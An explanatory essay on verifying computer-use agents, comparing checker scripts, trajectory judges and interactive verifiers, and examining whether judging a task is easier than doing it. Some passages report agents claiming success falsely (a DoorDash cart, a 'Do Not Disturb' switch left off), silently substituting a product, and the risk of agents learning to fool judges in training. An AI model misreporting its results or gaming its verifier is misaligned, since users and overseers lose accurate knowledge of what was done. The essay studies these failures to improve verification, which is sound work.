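# Is it easier to verify an interface task than to perform it?

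## Interface agents and the problem of deciding whether they succeeded

An interface agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in software by viewing the screen and clicking, typing or issuing commands. Depending on the software, researchers also call such systems GUI (graphical user interface) agents, computer-use agents or web agents. Their appeal is that they can work with more software than ordinary automation, which needs a channel built for programs. A lot of software has no such channel, including older business systems in finance and healthcare. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such agents learn, argues that an agent working through the screen can operate any system that a person can.

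A person or a program then has to decide whether the agent did the job. A quick look at the result can mislead, and some tasks need much more checking than that. Checking still looks like the easier part because seeing a confirmation page takes far less time than finding and ordering a book.

### One order, from instruction to end state

Suppose a user types, "Order a paperback copy of *Middlemarch* and have it sent to my home address." The agent receives this instruction and a screenshot of a browser. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, generates a line or two of reasoning and selects an action, such as a click on the screen. The shop's page changes, the agent gets a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats as the agent searches for the book, chooses an edition, adds it to the basket, enters the address and pays. After dozens of steps, the agent stops and typically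 reports that the order is complete.

The record of one attempt, with its screenshots, actions and the agent's written reasoning in order, is the trajectory. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, write it as a sequence, which in slightly changed letters is

$$\tau = (o_1, (w_1, a_1), o_2, (w_2, a_2), \ldots, o_n)$$

where $o_i$ is what the agent observed at step $i$, $w_i$ the reasoning it wrote and $a_i$ the action it took.

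The end state is everything true of the software when the attempt stops, whether or not the screen shows it. In the book example, that includes a row in the shop's order database with a title, an edition, an address and a payment status. It also includes anything else the agent changed along the way, such as a second copy left in the basket. The hidden state is the part of the end state that the trajectory does not show. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction when they model the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting on incomplete information. In their model, a latent state includes files, databases, application memory and network state, and the agent's observations reveal only some of it.

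In ordinary tasks, an agent's steps can look right while the end state is wrong. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks on live websites, using software that captures and blocks the last request so that no real purchase goes through. One agent was told to order a Big Mac and twenty McNuggets on the delivery service DoorDash. Over 161 actions, it found the restaurant, filled the cart, wrote "Both items are correct" and went on to the checkout page. The final request lacked the field identifying the cart, so it could not have placed an order, but anyone relying on the agent's own account would have thought the task was done.

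### What counts as success

A success function $r^*(g, \tau, s)$ maps an attempt to 1 or 0, where $g$ is the instruction, $\tau$ the trajectory and $s$ the end state. In the book example, $r^*$ is 1 if the shop has a paid order for a paperback of *Middlemarch* to the right address, and 0 otherwise. The trajectory is an input because some rules concern how the agent reached the end state. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for model judges, counts even a correct answer as a failure if the agent did not obtain or check it through the software.

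Someone has to decide what counts as success, and projects decide differently. *Explorer* (2025), which generates training data for web agents, uses a judge prompt that counts an order as successful once the product is in the cart and only the purchase is pending. ClawBench gives its agents a fake credit card and fails any agent that does not try to pay with it where payment is due. An agent that brings *Middlemarch* to the checkout page and stops there therefore succeeds under the first rule and fails under the second. Better evidence would not settle that disagreement, because it concerns what the user meant. An agent can also miss the user's meaning in subtler ways. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) lists choosing an entirely wrong product and silently swapping an unavailable item for a similar one as separate types of failure. An agent that finds the paperback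 sold out and orders the hardback without telling the user commits the second, even though the user does get the novel.

Scoring every task as either 1 or 0 is also a simplification. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to a widely used benchmark of desktop tasks, replaced binary scoring with partial reward. Hu and colleagues object more broadly that purchasing, scheduling and document editing involve correct procedure and personal preference, which a test applied at the end rarely captures in full. Much of the work on verifiers still uses binary scoring, which at least provides a definite answer against which to check each verdict.

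In practice, nobody can observe $r^*$ directly. Developers instead have a verdict, $\tilde{r}$, from a verifier, meaning anything that decides whether an attempt succeeded. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy reward signals, makes the same distinction between the reward the designer intends and the reward the verifier produces.

### Where the verdicts go

Testing is the most visible use of these verdicts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring them. In the original OSWorld, as described in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), each task consists of an instruction, a saved copy of a virtual machine to start from, and a script that inspects the machine's final state and returns a score. The main result is the share of attempts that pass, so wrong verdicts directly affect it. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong,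 Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. In most of the wrong cases, the agent had done the task and the benchmark's check had rejected it; in the rest, the task itself was broken. One benchmark failed an agent that had correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts on a books forum. The sample included only recorded failures, so the audit doesn't show how many recorded successes were undeserved.

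Developers also use verdicts to select training examples. They collect many attempts, keep those the verifier accepts, and train a model to imitate them. Rejecting a good attempt wastes computing time, while accepting a failed one trains the model to imitate a failure. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, report a 6.9% gain for agents trained on attempts filtered by their own model-based verifier.

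The third use is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries tasks over and over and a training algorithm makes the actions in rewarded attempts more likely. The verdict is the reward. In the usual arrangement, as Hu and colleagues describe it, the agent gets 1 on completing the task and 0 at every step before that, over attempts of 50 to 200 steps. Future rewards normally count for slightly less than immediate ones. Leave that discount out, and the quantity that training pushes up, the expected total reward of the agent's policy $\pi$, reduces to a single probability:

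$$J(\pi) = P_\pi(\tilde{r} = 1)$$

This is the probability that the verifier accepts the attempt. The designer wanted a high $P_\pi(r^* = 1)$, the probability that the attempt succeeds. Training has access only to the verifier's verdicts, so where the two probabilities differ, it favours acceptance over success. Li and colleagues regard wrongly accepted failures as especially damaging in this setting because accepting a failure reinforces the behaviour that produced it.

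### Kinds of verifier

A checker script is a program, usually written for one task, that reads the end state and returns success or failure. For the book, it would query the shop's order table. In a shopping episode from *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), a click on "Add to Cart" changes the store's data, and the script reads that change.

A trajectory judge is a model that uses only the recorded trajectory to decide whether the agent succeeded. It would check the screenshots and the agent's reasoning for evidence such as a confirmation page with the right title.

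An interactive verifier is a model that gathers new evidence from the live software after the attempt has ended, for example by opening the account's order history. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built one that can look at the screen, read files, query databases, and abstain when the evidence is inconclusive.

These three differ in the evidence they use. The survey by Hu and colleagues sorts rewards instead by how developers produce them, and arrives at a different three:

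- Rule-based rewards compute a score from explicit conditions on the interface or the data behind it.
- LLM-as-judge rewards come from a general-purpose model with instructions to evaluate the attempt (LLM stands for large language model).
- Learned rewards come from a function or model that developers fit for the purpose.

The categories in the two schemes do not match exactly. Rule-based verification includes checker scripts, but also checks as narrow as whether a click landed inside the right button. The survey discusses interactive verification under LLM-as-judge because that method also relies on a model's judgement. According to the survey, learned rewards have mattered most for teaching agents to hit the right spot on the screen. Deciding whether a whole task succeeded has therefore mostly relied on either rules or a model's judgement.

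### Counting a verifier's mistakes

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at ordering books, 40 of them succeed, and a verifier passes judgement on each. The numbers are invented.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeded | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Attempt failed | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The 12 failed attempts that the verifier accepts are false successes, or false positives. The 4 successful attempts that it rejects are false rejections, or false negatives.

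Precision is the share of accepted attempts that actually succeeded, here 36 out of 48, or 75%. This is the measure that matters when selecting training examples, so Lù and colleagues rank judges by it. Recall is the share of real successes that the verifier accepts, here 36 out of 40, or 90%. Making a verifier stricter usually raises precision but lowers recall, and making it more lenient usually does the opposite.

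Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. Here it is 85%, the mean of 90% and 80% (48 out of 60). Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 84%, but it can overrate a careless verifier when one outcome is common. A verifier that rejected all 100 attempts without looking would have a plain accuracy of 60% and a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. Published figures have this problem too. On a deliberately hard subset of *OSReward*, where 70% of the attempts are failures, the best judge's plain accuracy was 69.7%, about the same as it would be for a verifier that rejected every attempt.

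Precision also depends on how good the agent is. Suppose the same verifier, which accepts 90% of successes and rejects 80% of failures, judges an agent that succeeds in only 10 attempts out of 100. It now accepts 9 successes and 18 failures, so its precision falls from 75% to 33%. Agents do differ this much in practice. The eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested passed between 3.3% and 33.3% of the tasks. Precision measured on one agent's attempts is therefore a rather poor guide to precision on those of a much weaker or stronger agent.

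All of these measures also require knowing which attempts succeeded. That usually means relying on human labels, and people disagree about borderline cases. When a second expert reviewed one set of attempts for Lù and colleagues, the two experts agreed 89.3% of the time on whether an attempt had succeeded.

### Reliable, or easy to extend

Checker scripts tend to be precise, meaning that most of the attempts they pass are real successes. Lù and colleagues compared the rules from five web benchmarks with expert labels and found that the rules had a precision of 83.8%, while none of the model judges they tried (with the models of early 2025) reached 70%. But the rules had a recall of only 55.9%, so they rejected close to half of the attempts that the experts counted as successes. A rule checks for one way of succeeding, and an agent may find a listing or a route that the rule's writer did not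 think of.

The larger difficulty is that somebody has to write the script, and a script that looks for *Middlemarch* in an order table can't be used to check whether an agent renamed a folder correctly. Sun and colleagues note in *OSReward* that hand-written verifiers cover a limited set of curated tasks and can't be applied to old recordings whose software is no longer running. People can label attempts instead, but this is slow. Labelling and checking the 1,019 attempts in that benchmark took people roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per attempt.

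A model judge needs no new code for a new task. The same prompt works for the book, the folder and the insurance quote, so extending it takes almost no work. But it makes more errors than task-specific code, and in *OSReward* those errors are mostly failures accepted as successes. The most accurate judge there cost around $100 for one pass over the benchmark. That is about ten cents a verdict, or roughly $100,000 for every million verdicts used in training. Cheaper judges were generally less accurate, especially on the hard cases.

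Hu and colleagues call this an accuracy–generality trade-off, and elsewhere a tension between reliability and scalability. Accurate rewards take a lot of work to write for each task, while rewards that apply to any task err more often. They expect developers to respond by combining executable checks with model judgement, and leave open whether the result will stay reliable as tasks spread beyond benchmarks.

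The trade-off holds for existing verifiers but need not hold for all possible ones. If judging an attempt is much easier than producing a successful one, a modest, general-purpose verifier should be able to supervise a strong agent, and most of the trade-off would disappear. This is plausible for the paperback order, which took dozens of steps to place but can be checked in the order history in two or three. It is much less plausible if the instruction was to order the cheapest copy on sale anywhere, because confirming that seems to require repeating much of the search. For which tasks is verifying easier than performing, and can a reward signal for interface agents be both reliable and easy to extend to new tasks?

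## The argument that a cheap judge can supervise a capable agent

A purchase is the simplest example of a task that is easier to check than to perform. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses one much like the *Middlemarch* order, in which a user wants a textbook on reinforcement learning. The agent has to open a shopping app, search for the book, place the order and pay. The judge only has to open the order page and see whether the book is on it. Cui and colleagues call this property "easy to verify, hard to solve" and think many interface tasks have it. They built an interactive verifier on that assumption and report that the same model did better as a judge than as an agent.

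Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Success is a property of the result, not of the path. If the shop has a paid order for the right book, it doesn't matter which links the agent clicked.
2. The judge can observe that result.
3. Observing it takes less work or skill than producing it.
4. The judge's remaining errors are rare enough, and hard enough to exploit, for the use that developers make of its verdicts.

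If all four hold, a general-purpose judge can replace the task-specific scripts, and the reliability–scalability tension is gone.

A judge can have far less to do than the agent and still get one verdict in ten wrong, so the argument needs its separate premise about the judge's errors.

### Where the claim comes from

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to train agents on human feedback. A user rates outcomes, a model learns from the ratings to predict what the user wants, and reinforcement learning trains an agent to score well on that model. One of the proposal's two assumptions is that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". If so, users can train agents to do things they can't do themselves. Users who only rate outcomes don't need to know which steps lead to success, as they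 would if they had to demonstrate the task, because they can leave that to the training algorithm.

Leike and colleagues also name yes-or-no questions as an exception. An agent can pick one of the two answers without doing any work, but checking it can mean working out the answer from scratch. If asked, "Has the Berlin office paid its March invoice?", an agent can reply "yes" without opening the accounts, and the judge then has to find the invoice itself. Leike and colleagues think the assumption that checking is easier than doing holds again once the user also wants an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce.

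In the best-known statement of the argument, the 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei observes that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Engineers need years to write the code behind Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Answering a question in BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard research questions, can require an agent to browse hundreds of websites, but a person with a proposed answer can search directly for whether it meets the question's conditions.

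Wei doesn't claim that every task is easier to check than to do. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Someone can propose a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people could take years of study.

Wei derives a "verifier's law" from the asymmetry: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five properties make a task verifiable. People agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed. The evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If that's right, the historical record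 contains few tasks that are hard to verify, so it provides little evidence about how training would go on them.

Wei points out that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key for a mathematics competition or a good set of tests for a programming problem. The equivalent for an interface task is a checker script, which the cheap judge was supposed to make unnecessary. The argument therefore applies only to tasks that are easy to verify without preparation, and there are presumably fewer of those.

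If judging is easier, developers may also be overpaying for judges. *Variation in Verification* (2025) cites Wei's asymmetry in questioning the common practice of using the strongest available models as verifiers, and suggests that simpler ones might sometimes be enough. Its experiments vary the difficulty of the problem and the abilities of the models that solve and check it. The paper expects its findings to extend to any domain "where correctness can be reliably defined and checked", but whether interface tasks meet that condition is disputed.

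### The analogy with NP

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, seems to give the claim firmer support. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" answer has a short proof, or certificate, that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems have certificates that are quick to check but cannot be solved quickly by any method.

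Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Cook argues that generative AI's unreliability matters less where answers are much easier to check than to produce. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar case for reasoning problems, where a solver has to discover a consistent chain of deductions but a checker only has to confirm that each step is valid.

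*Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) uses the analogy much more loosely. It assumes that language models find verifying easier than answering, on the grounds that most people accept P ≠ NP and that language models are aligned with most people. This is a weak reason, because a model can be aligned with majority opinion about complexity theory and still be bad at checking things.

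P ≠ NP is a conjecture about problems that have certificates, as all problems in NP do. It does not establish how many of the tasks people give agents have them. It also doesn't explain why the book order is quicker to check than to place. Searching a shop and paying are not hard computations, so both ordering and checking count as easy in complexity theory. Checking is quicker because the shop's developers built a page that gathers the relevant facts in one place. That page is a certificate in a looser sense, an observation that settles whether the task was done, but other software may have nothing like it.

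A certificate is also useless to a judge that can't get at it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes tasks whose correct answer depends on context missing from the prompt, and gives that context the role of the certificate. In slightly changed letters, its verifier computes

$$V(x, y, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = g(x, c) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

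where $x$ is the task, $y$ the proposed answer, $c$ the missing context and $g$ the rule that gives the correct answer. A verifier that has $c$ can check $y$ efficiently, even where finding $y$ from $x$ alone is hard. For *Middlemarch*, $c$ would be the shop's record of the order. An interactive verifier can look it up, but a trajectory judge has it only if the agent happened to open it before stopping. The paper itself warns that its comparison with NP concerns structure and is not a formal equivalence.

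In other tasks, nobody can write down $g$. A comment on John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a 2024 blog post about delegating work to AI, gives the example of buying a fridge. The buyer can't specify a test that a fridge would pass if and only if it were the best one for the buyer's long-term values, so there is nothing definite for a certificate to prove. A reply objects that this has little to do with the amount of computation, because choosing the best fridge is not a problem in the mathematical sense. That seems right, and it means that a faster or cleverer judge wouldn't help.

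### Tasks that break the premises

Opponents can accept everything about the paperback example and still object that purchases with a clear order page are an unusually favourable sample, and that a judge which does well on them may fail elsewhere without anyone noticing.

The premise that only the result matters holds for many tasks. In one desktop task that Cui and colleagues reviewed, the agent had to change the Chrome browser's language to Korean. It used typed system commands instead of the menus, and the benchmark's script marked the attempt as a failure. Cui and colleagues list this as a wrong verdict, and they are right if the user only wanted a browser in Korean. The result is not enough to judge an instruction such as "Pay this invoice, but show me the amount before you confirm." Two attempts could leave the same payment in the same account even if only one showed the user the amount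 first. The recording may well show which one did, but the judge then has to go through the attempt instead of glancing at one page.

People can also disagree about which result counts as success, as with the order left unpaid at the checkout. Keles, a blogger whom Wei recommends, doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system.

Interfaces often make the result observable. Hu and colleagues regard this as an advantage over free text, since a task can leave behind a new web address, a changed page or a confirmed database transaction. The paperback order satisfies the premise as long as the judge can open the order history. Cui and colleagues describe a task that did not satisfy it, an instruction to switch on "Do Not Disturb" on an Ubuntu computer. The agent opened the notification panel and clicked the switch, but the panel closed and the next screenshot showed only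 the desktop. The agent reported success. The recording did not show whether the switch was on, so a trajectory judge could only have guessed. Their interactive verifier reopened the panel and found the switch off. Whether a judge can observe the result therefore depends on its access as well as on the task.

Checking the result must also be less work than producing it. This is true of an order, which the judge can check with one look at the order page. But suppose a user asks for the total of 200 scanned receipts to go into a tax form. The judge can see the total immediately, but has to read and add up the receipts to know whether it is right, as in Wei's example of the long sum.

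*Hallucination Stations* (2025) goes further, claiming that verifying a task is often harder than performing it. Its example is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Verifying by brute force that a route is the shortest means comparing it with every other route, and the number of routes grows factorially with the number of cities. The paper also argues that if a task requires more computation than a language model can carry out, a second model can't reliably check the first one's answer, because checking would in general require at least as much computation. The example supports the paper's point for claims that no better solution exists, but the general argument is much weaker, since checking the two prime factors of a large number takes far less computation than finding them.

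Even the paperback order is easy to check only if the question is whether it exists. If the agent also accepted a paid membership at checkout, the order page might not show it. Confirming that the agent changed nothing else could take many more checks.

Wentworth makes a broader version of this complaint. He expects that if he picked a keyboard or a refrigerator in his house at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed that would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know to look for these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. One reply in the discussion is that the claim he attacks is only comparative, and that judging a refrigerator may be hard but still easier than making one as good. The two points can both be right, because the reply defends the premise that judging takes less work than producing, while the hidden flaws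 count against the premise that the judge's errors are rare enough.

How rare is rare enough depends on what developers do with the verdicts. Suppose they let an agent attempt a task $N$ times, choose at random among the attempts that the judge accepts, and choose at random among all of them if it accepts none. Cui and colleagues derive the chance that the chosen attempt is a success:

$$P(N) = \frac{pa}{\alpha}\,(1 - \beta^N) + p(1-a)\,\beta^{N-1}$$

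Here $p$ is the agent's success rate and $a$ is the judge's accuracy, assumed to be the same on successes and failures. The judge accepts any one attempt with probability $\alpha = pa + (1-p)(1-a)$ and rejects it with probability $\beta = 1 - \alpha$. The first term covers cases where the judge accepts at least one attempt, and the second covers cases where it rejects them all. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time and a judge that is right 90% of the time, five attempts raise the chance of success to about 54%. More attempts raise it toward 69%, the judge's precision on this agent, but never above it. If the judge is right only half the time, extra attempts don't help.

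So a judge that makes ordinary errors can be good enough to choose among attempts if its errors are independent from one attempt to the next, as the formula assumes. Independence is plausible for the paperback order if the judge occasionally misreads a clear order page, but not for "Do Not Disturb" if every recording ends on the same uninformative desktop and the judge tends to accept the agent's report. In that case, the judge would keep accepting failed attempts, and more attempts wouldn't help.

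Judging is harder in reinforcement learning, because the agent changes in response to the verdicts. The evidence from Cui and colleagues is fairly encouraging. They trained a small agent on 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks, with 16 attempts at each, and compared different judges as the source of reward. With their own verifier, the agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the OSWorld benchmark, rose from 22.4% to 34.3%, which was 3.8 percentage points higher than with the next best judge. Even a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot produced some improvement. But they made only one pass over the tasks, so the agent had limited opportunity to learn what fools a judge.

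## What "easier" can mean, and how to measure it

The case for a cheap judge assumes that confirming a result takes less work or skill than producing it. Work and skill can each mean several things, and a developer who finds an interface task easier to judge than to perform may have any of these in mind:

- The judge needs fewer steps or observations than the agent, such as one look at an order page instead of thirty clicks.
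- The judge uses fewer tokens, the small units of text and image by which providers charge for models, and so costs less.
- The same model is right more often as a judge than it succeeds as an agent.
- A weaker model, one that could not do the task, can still judge it.
- People have less work to do for each new task.

All five plausibly hold for the *Middlemarch* order. A small model that fails to complete the shop's checkout form may still be able to read "paperback, paid" on the order page, and nobody has to write code to check the order.

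On other tasks, these measures diverge. A judge that has to add up the 200 receipts for the tax form again saves no steps or money, but it can still be accurate. If the model gets the total wrong one time in five, and its errors as a judge are independent of its errors as an agent, it accepts 80% of the right totals and rejects nearly all the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 90%.

Which of two verifiers does less work can also depend on whether one counts steps, screenshots or tokens. Cui and colleagues compared their interactive verifier, VAGEN, with a judge that takes no steps in the software and only reads up to 15 screenshots from the recording. VAGEN took 17.4 steps per attempt and wrote more than the judge (1,218 tokens against 832), but it looked at fewer screenshots (11.9 on average against 14.1). Without its tools for interacting with the software, VAGEN needed only 6.4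 steps, but its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.5%.

Published figures are less clear about whether a weaker model is enough. VAGEN normally runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. Its accuracy was barely lower, at 82.0%, with Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model built for speed. But Gemini 3 Flash is also a fair agent. Results in Sun and colleagues' *VeriCUA* imply that it completes about 44% of OSWorld's desktop tasks, so its success as a judge doesn't show that a model unable to do a task can judge it. A stronger model also doesn't always judge better. When Sun and colleagues moved three verifiers from Gemini 3 Flash to the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, balanced accuracy on a set of hard recordings rose by 0.9 points for their own verifier and fell by 2.1 and 4.1 points for the other two.

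A checker script can be quick to run and very accurate, but it takes human work to write before it can judge any attempts. *OpenComputer* (2026) scored 120 attempts at computer tasks with both a hard-coded verifier and a model judge. The verifier agreed with human annotators on 113 attempts and the judge on 95. If writing a script costs $F$, and each verdict from a model judge costs $c$ more than running the script, the script becomes cheaper only after $F/c$ attempts at the same task. With invented prices of 50 dollars for the programming and ten cents for each verdict, that is 500 attempts. Cui and colleagues made 16 attempts at each of their training tasks, so a model judge would have cost 1.60 dollars per task at those prices.

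Developers can lower $F$ by having a model write the script. *SCALECUA* (2026) does this for more than 22,000 desktop tasks. In an audit of 160 examples, its scripts agreed with expert labels 82.5% of the time, so the method reduced human work but produced a fair number of wrong verdicts.

### The generation–verification gap

The phrase "verification is easier than generation" got a formal counterpart from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*. They wanted to know when a language model can improve by training on those of its own answers that it judges to be good. For a generator $f$, which produces answers, and a verifier $g$, which scores them, they define the generation–verification gap as

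$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

$J(f)$ is the average quality of the generator's answers, or the share that are right if every answer is either right or wrong. The verifier gives each answer a score, $\hat{u}_g$, and $w$ turns that score into a weight, for instance 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ is the generator's answers after this reweighting. The gap is therefore how much average quality improves when the answers are reweighted by the verifier's scores.

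If the verifier only accepts or rejects, its precision is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, and the gap is precision minus success rate. In the earlier example of 100 book orders, the agent succeeded 40% of the time and the verifier's precision was 75%, so the gap was 35 percentage points. If a verifier accepts everything, its precision equals the agent's success rate and the gap is zero.

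The possible improvement shrinks as the generator gets better. If the generator is right 99% of the time, the gap can be at most one percentage point, however good the verifier is. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement still possible on that question.

This definition covers accuracy, and we can change $g$ to test whether a weaker model is enough. It leaves out steps, tokens and human effort, so a verifier that takes a week per answer has the same gap as one that reaches the same verdicts in a second.

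Song and colleagues measured the gap by drawing 128 answers to each question from models of various sizes and having a model score every answer. On 3,610 trivia questions, the Qwen-2 models they tabulate had gaps below one point, even though the largest answered about 41% correctly. Answering and checking these questions draw on the same knowledge, so a model that doesn't know a fact has no independent way to recognise it.

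The sudoku results are more surprising, because a finished grid is supposed to be easy to check. On 288 four-by-four puzzles, only the largest models gained much from checking their own solutions. The Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised that by 17 points. The version with 7 billion parameters solved 2.1% and gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a grid still takes some reasoning, which the smaller models lacked, though they acknowledge that they reasoned backwards from the result. A model may therefore be unable to use a certificate even when it is short.

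They also paired different models as generator and verifier. The gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator, because a larger generator's remaining errors are harder to spot. When a small model checked a large one, the gap was not always positive. Using a cheap model to judge a capable agent involves the same pairing, although the experiment tested written answers and used models from 2024 or earlier.

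### When the thing judged is an attempt

In those experiments, the verifier received the whole answer. An attempt at a software task has more parts. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes verifiers for agent tasks, distinguishes the task statement, the state of the environment before the attempt, the trajectory, and the state afterwards. Benchmarks differ in which of these they give the verifier. In τ²-bench, which tests agents in conversations that can change a database, the verifier gets the messages and the database before and after. *PhoneWorld* (2026), which builds imitation phone apps for training agents, computes its verdict from only the agent's final answer and the app's final state, not from what the agent saw on the screen along the way.

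So the gap depends on the generator, the verifier, and the evidence $e$ that the verifier can get, and could be written as $\text{gap}(f, g, e)$. For the "Do Not Disturb" switch, the same judge would have no gap with only the recording and a large gap with the live software. A claim that a model "can verify" a task is incomplete unless it specifies what the model was allowed to look at.

Finding the evidence also takes skill. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges that can act, requires them to acquire evidence and inspect the environment as well as reach a verdict. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* points out that even a complete recording may show a failure in only one of many screenshots. Unlike a judge of a short text, a judge of an interface attempt can look in the wrong place as well as misjudge what it sees. If it has to inspect live software, it must also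 operate the interface, and it may get lost in the same unfamiliar menus where the agent failed. That would narrow the gap in difficulty between verifying and performing for the tasks where supervision matters most.

Measurement is also harder for interface tasks. Drawing 128 written answers to a question is easy, but every attempt at an interface task needs a fresh copy of the software and dozens of steps, so researchers often have only one attempt per task from each agent. Pooling attempts across tasks changes what precision measures. If a verifier can't distinguish good attempts from bad ones but can recognise easy tasks, and accepts only attempts at those, its pooled precision would be higher than the average success rate. It would still be useless for choosing among several attempts at the same task, and the gap as Song and colleagues define it, with the reweighting done separately for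 each question, would be zero.

### One model in both roles

The most direct comparison of performing and judging comes from Cui and colleagues, who used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for both. On the desktop benchmark OSWorld-Verified, the model completed 55.9% of the tasks in an average of 28.5 steps. It judged those attempts correctly 83.1% of the time, in an average of 17.4 steps. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, it completed 62.1% of the tasks in an average of 23.6 steps and judged the attempts correctly 93.1% of the time in an average of 16.5 steps. Cui and colleagues take the higher percentages for judging as proof that judging these tasks is easier.

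The percentages measure different things, though. An agent that clicked at random would complete almost none of these tasks, while a verifier that tossed a coin would be right half the time. A verifier that always said "success" without checking anything would be right whenever the agent succeeded, so its accuracy would equal the agent's success rate, 55.9% on OSWorld-Verified and 62.1% on AndroidWorld.

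With a weaker agent, the best constant answer is "failure", and a verifier has a higher baseline to beat. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much smaller model, completed only 22.4% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks, so always answering "failure" would be right 77.6% of the time. VAGEN scored 85.0% on these attempts, but a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot scored 72.9%, which is worse than always answering "failure".

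The same problem arises in *VeriCUA*, where Sun and colleagues also used one model, Gemini 3 Flash, as both agent and verifier. On ScienceBoard, a benchmark of tasks in scientific software, their reported precision, recall and false-positive rate imply that the agent succeeded about 24% of the time. A plain judge working from the recording was right 71.6% of the time. A verifier that rejected every attempt would have been right about 76% of the time, so comparing 72% with 24% doesn't show that judging is three times as easy as performing. The judge did have some skill, since it accepted 60.0% of the successes and rejected 75.2% of the failures, for a balanced accuracy of 67.6%.

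Cui and colleagues do not report balanced accuracy, but their figures are enough to work it out. If the agent's success rate is $p$, the verifier's precision is $q$ and its recall is $r$, then the share of failed attempts that the verifier accepts is

$$\frac{p\,r\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

For Claude's attempts on OSWorld-Verified, $p$ is 0.559, $q$ is 0.792 and $r$ is 0.944. The verifier therefore rejected about 69% of the failures. Averaging this with the 94.4% of successes it accepted gives a balanced accuracy of roughly 81.5%, well above the 50% it would get by always giving the same answer.

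That calculation treats the benchmark's scripts as correct, but they were often wrong. Two annotators reviewed the attempts that the scripts had marked as failures and agreed that 34 were successes. With those labels corrected, the agent's success rate rises to about 65%, and the verifier also does much better.

| Attempts judged by VAGEN | Best constant answer | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
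|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, OSWorld-Verified, script labels | 55.9% | 83.1% | about 81.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, OSWorld-Verified, human labels | about 65% | 92.9% | about 92% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld-Verified, script labels | 77.6% | 85.0% | about 85.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, AndroidWorld, script labels | about 56% | 93.1% | about 93% |

The precision and recall in the AndroidWorld row fit a success rate of 56% (65 of 116 attempts), not the 62.1% in the direct comparison, so the two sets of figures may come from different runs. The balanced accuracy is high either way.

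Song and colleagues' definition puts the agent and the verifier on one scale by expressing the verifier's skill as a gain in the agent's success rate. Under the script labels, 55.9% of all attempts on OSWorld-Verified succeeded, compared with 79.2% of those the verifier accepted, a pooled gap of 23 points. Under the human labels, the gap is about 29 points. Some of this gap may come from recognising easy tasks, because there was only one attempt at each. Still, the verifier clearly adds information, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to judge these attempts better than it would by guessing at random or accepting them all. It remains unclear how much easier judging the attempts is than performing the tasks.

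The step counts are directly comparable, and they show a smaller advantage. The verifier took 0.61 steps for each agent step on OSWorld-Verified and 0.70 on AndroidWorld. This saving is much smaller than the one for a book order that a judge can check on a single page. If a developer used this verifier in training, judging would take up around 40% of all steps.

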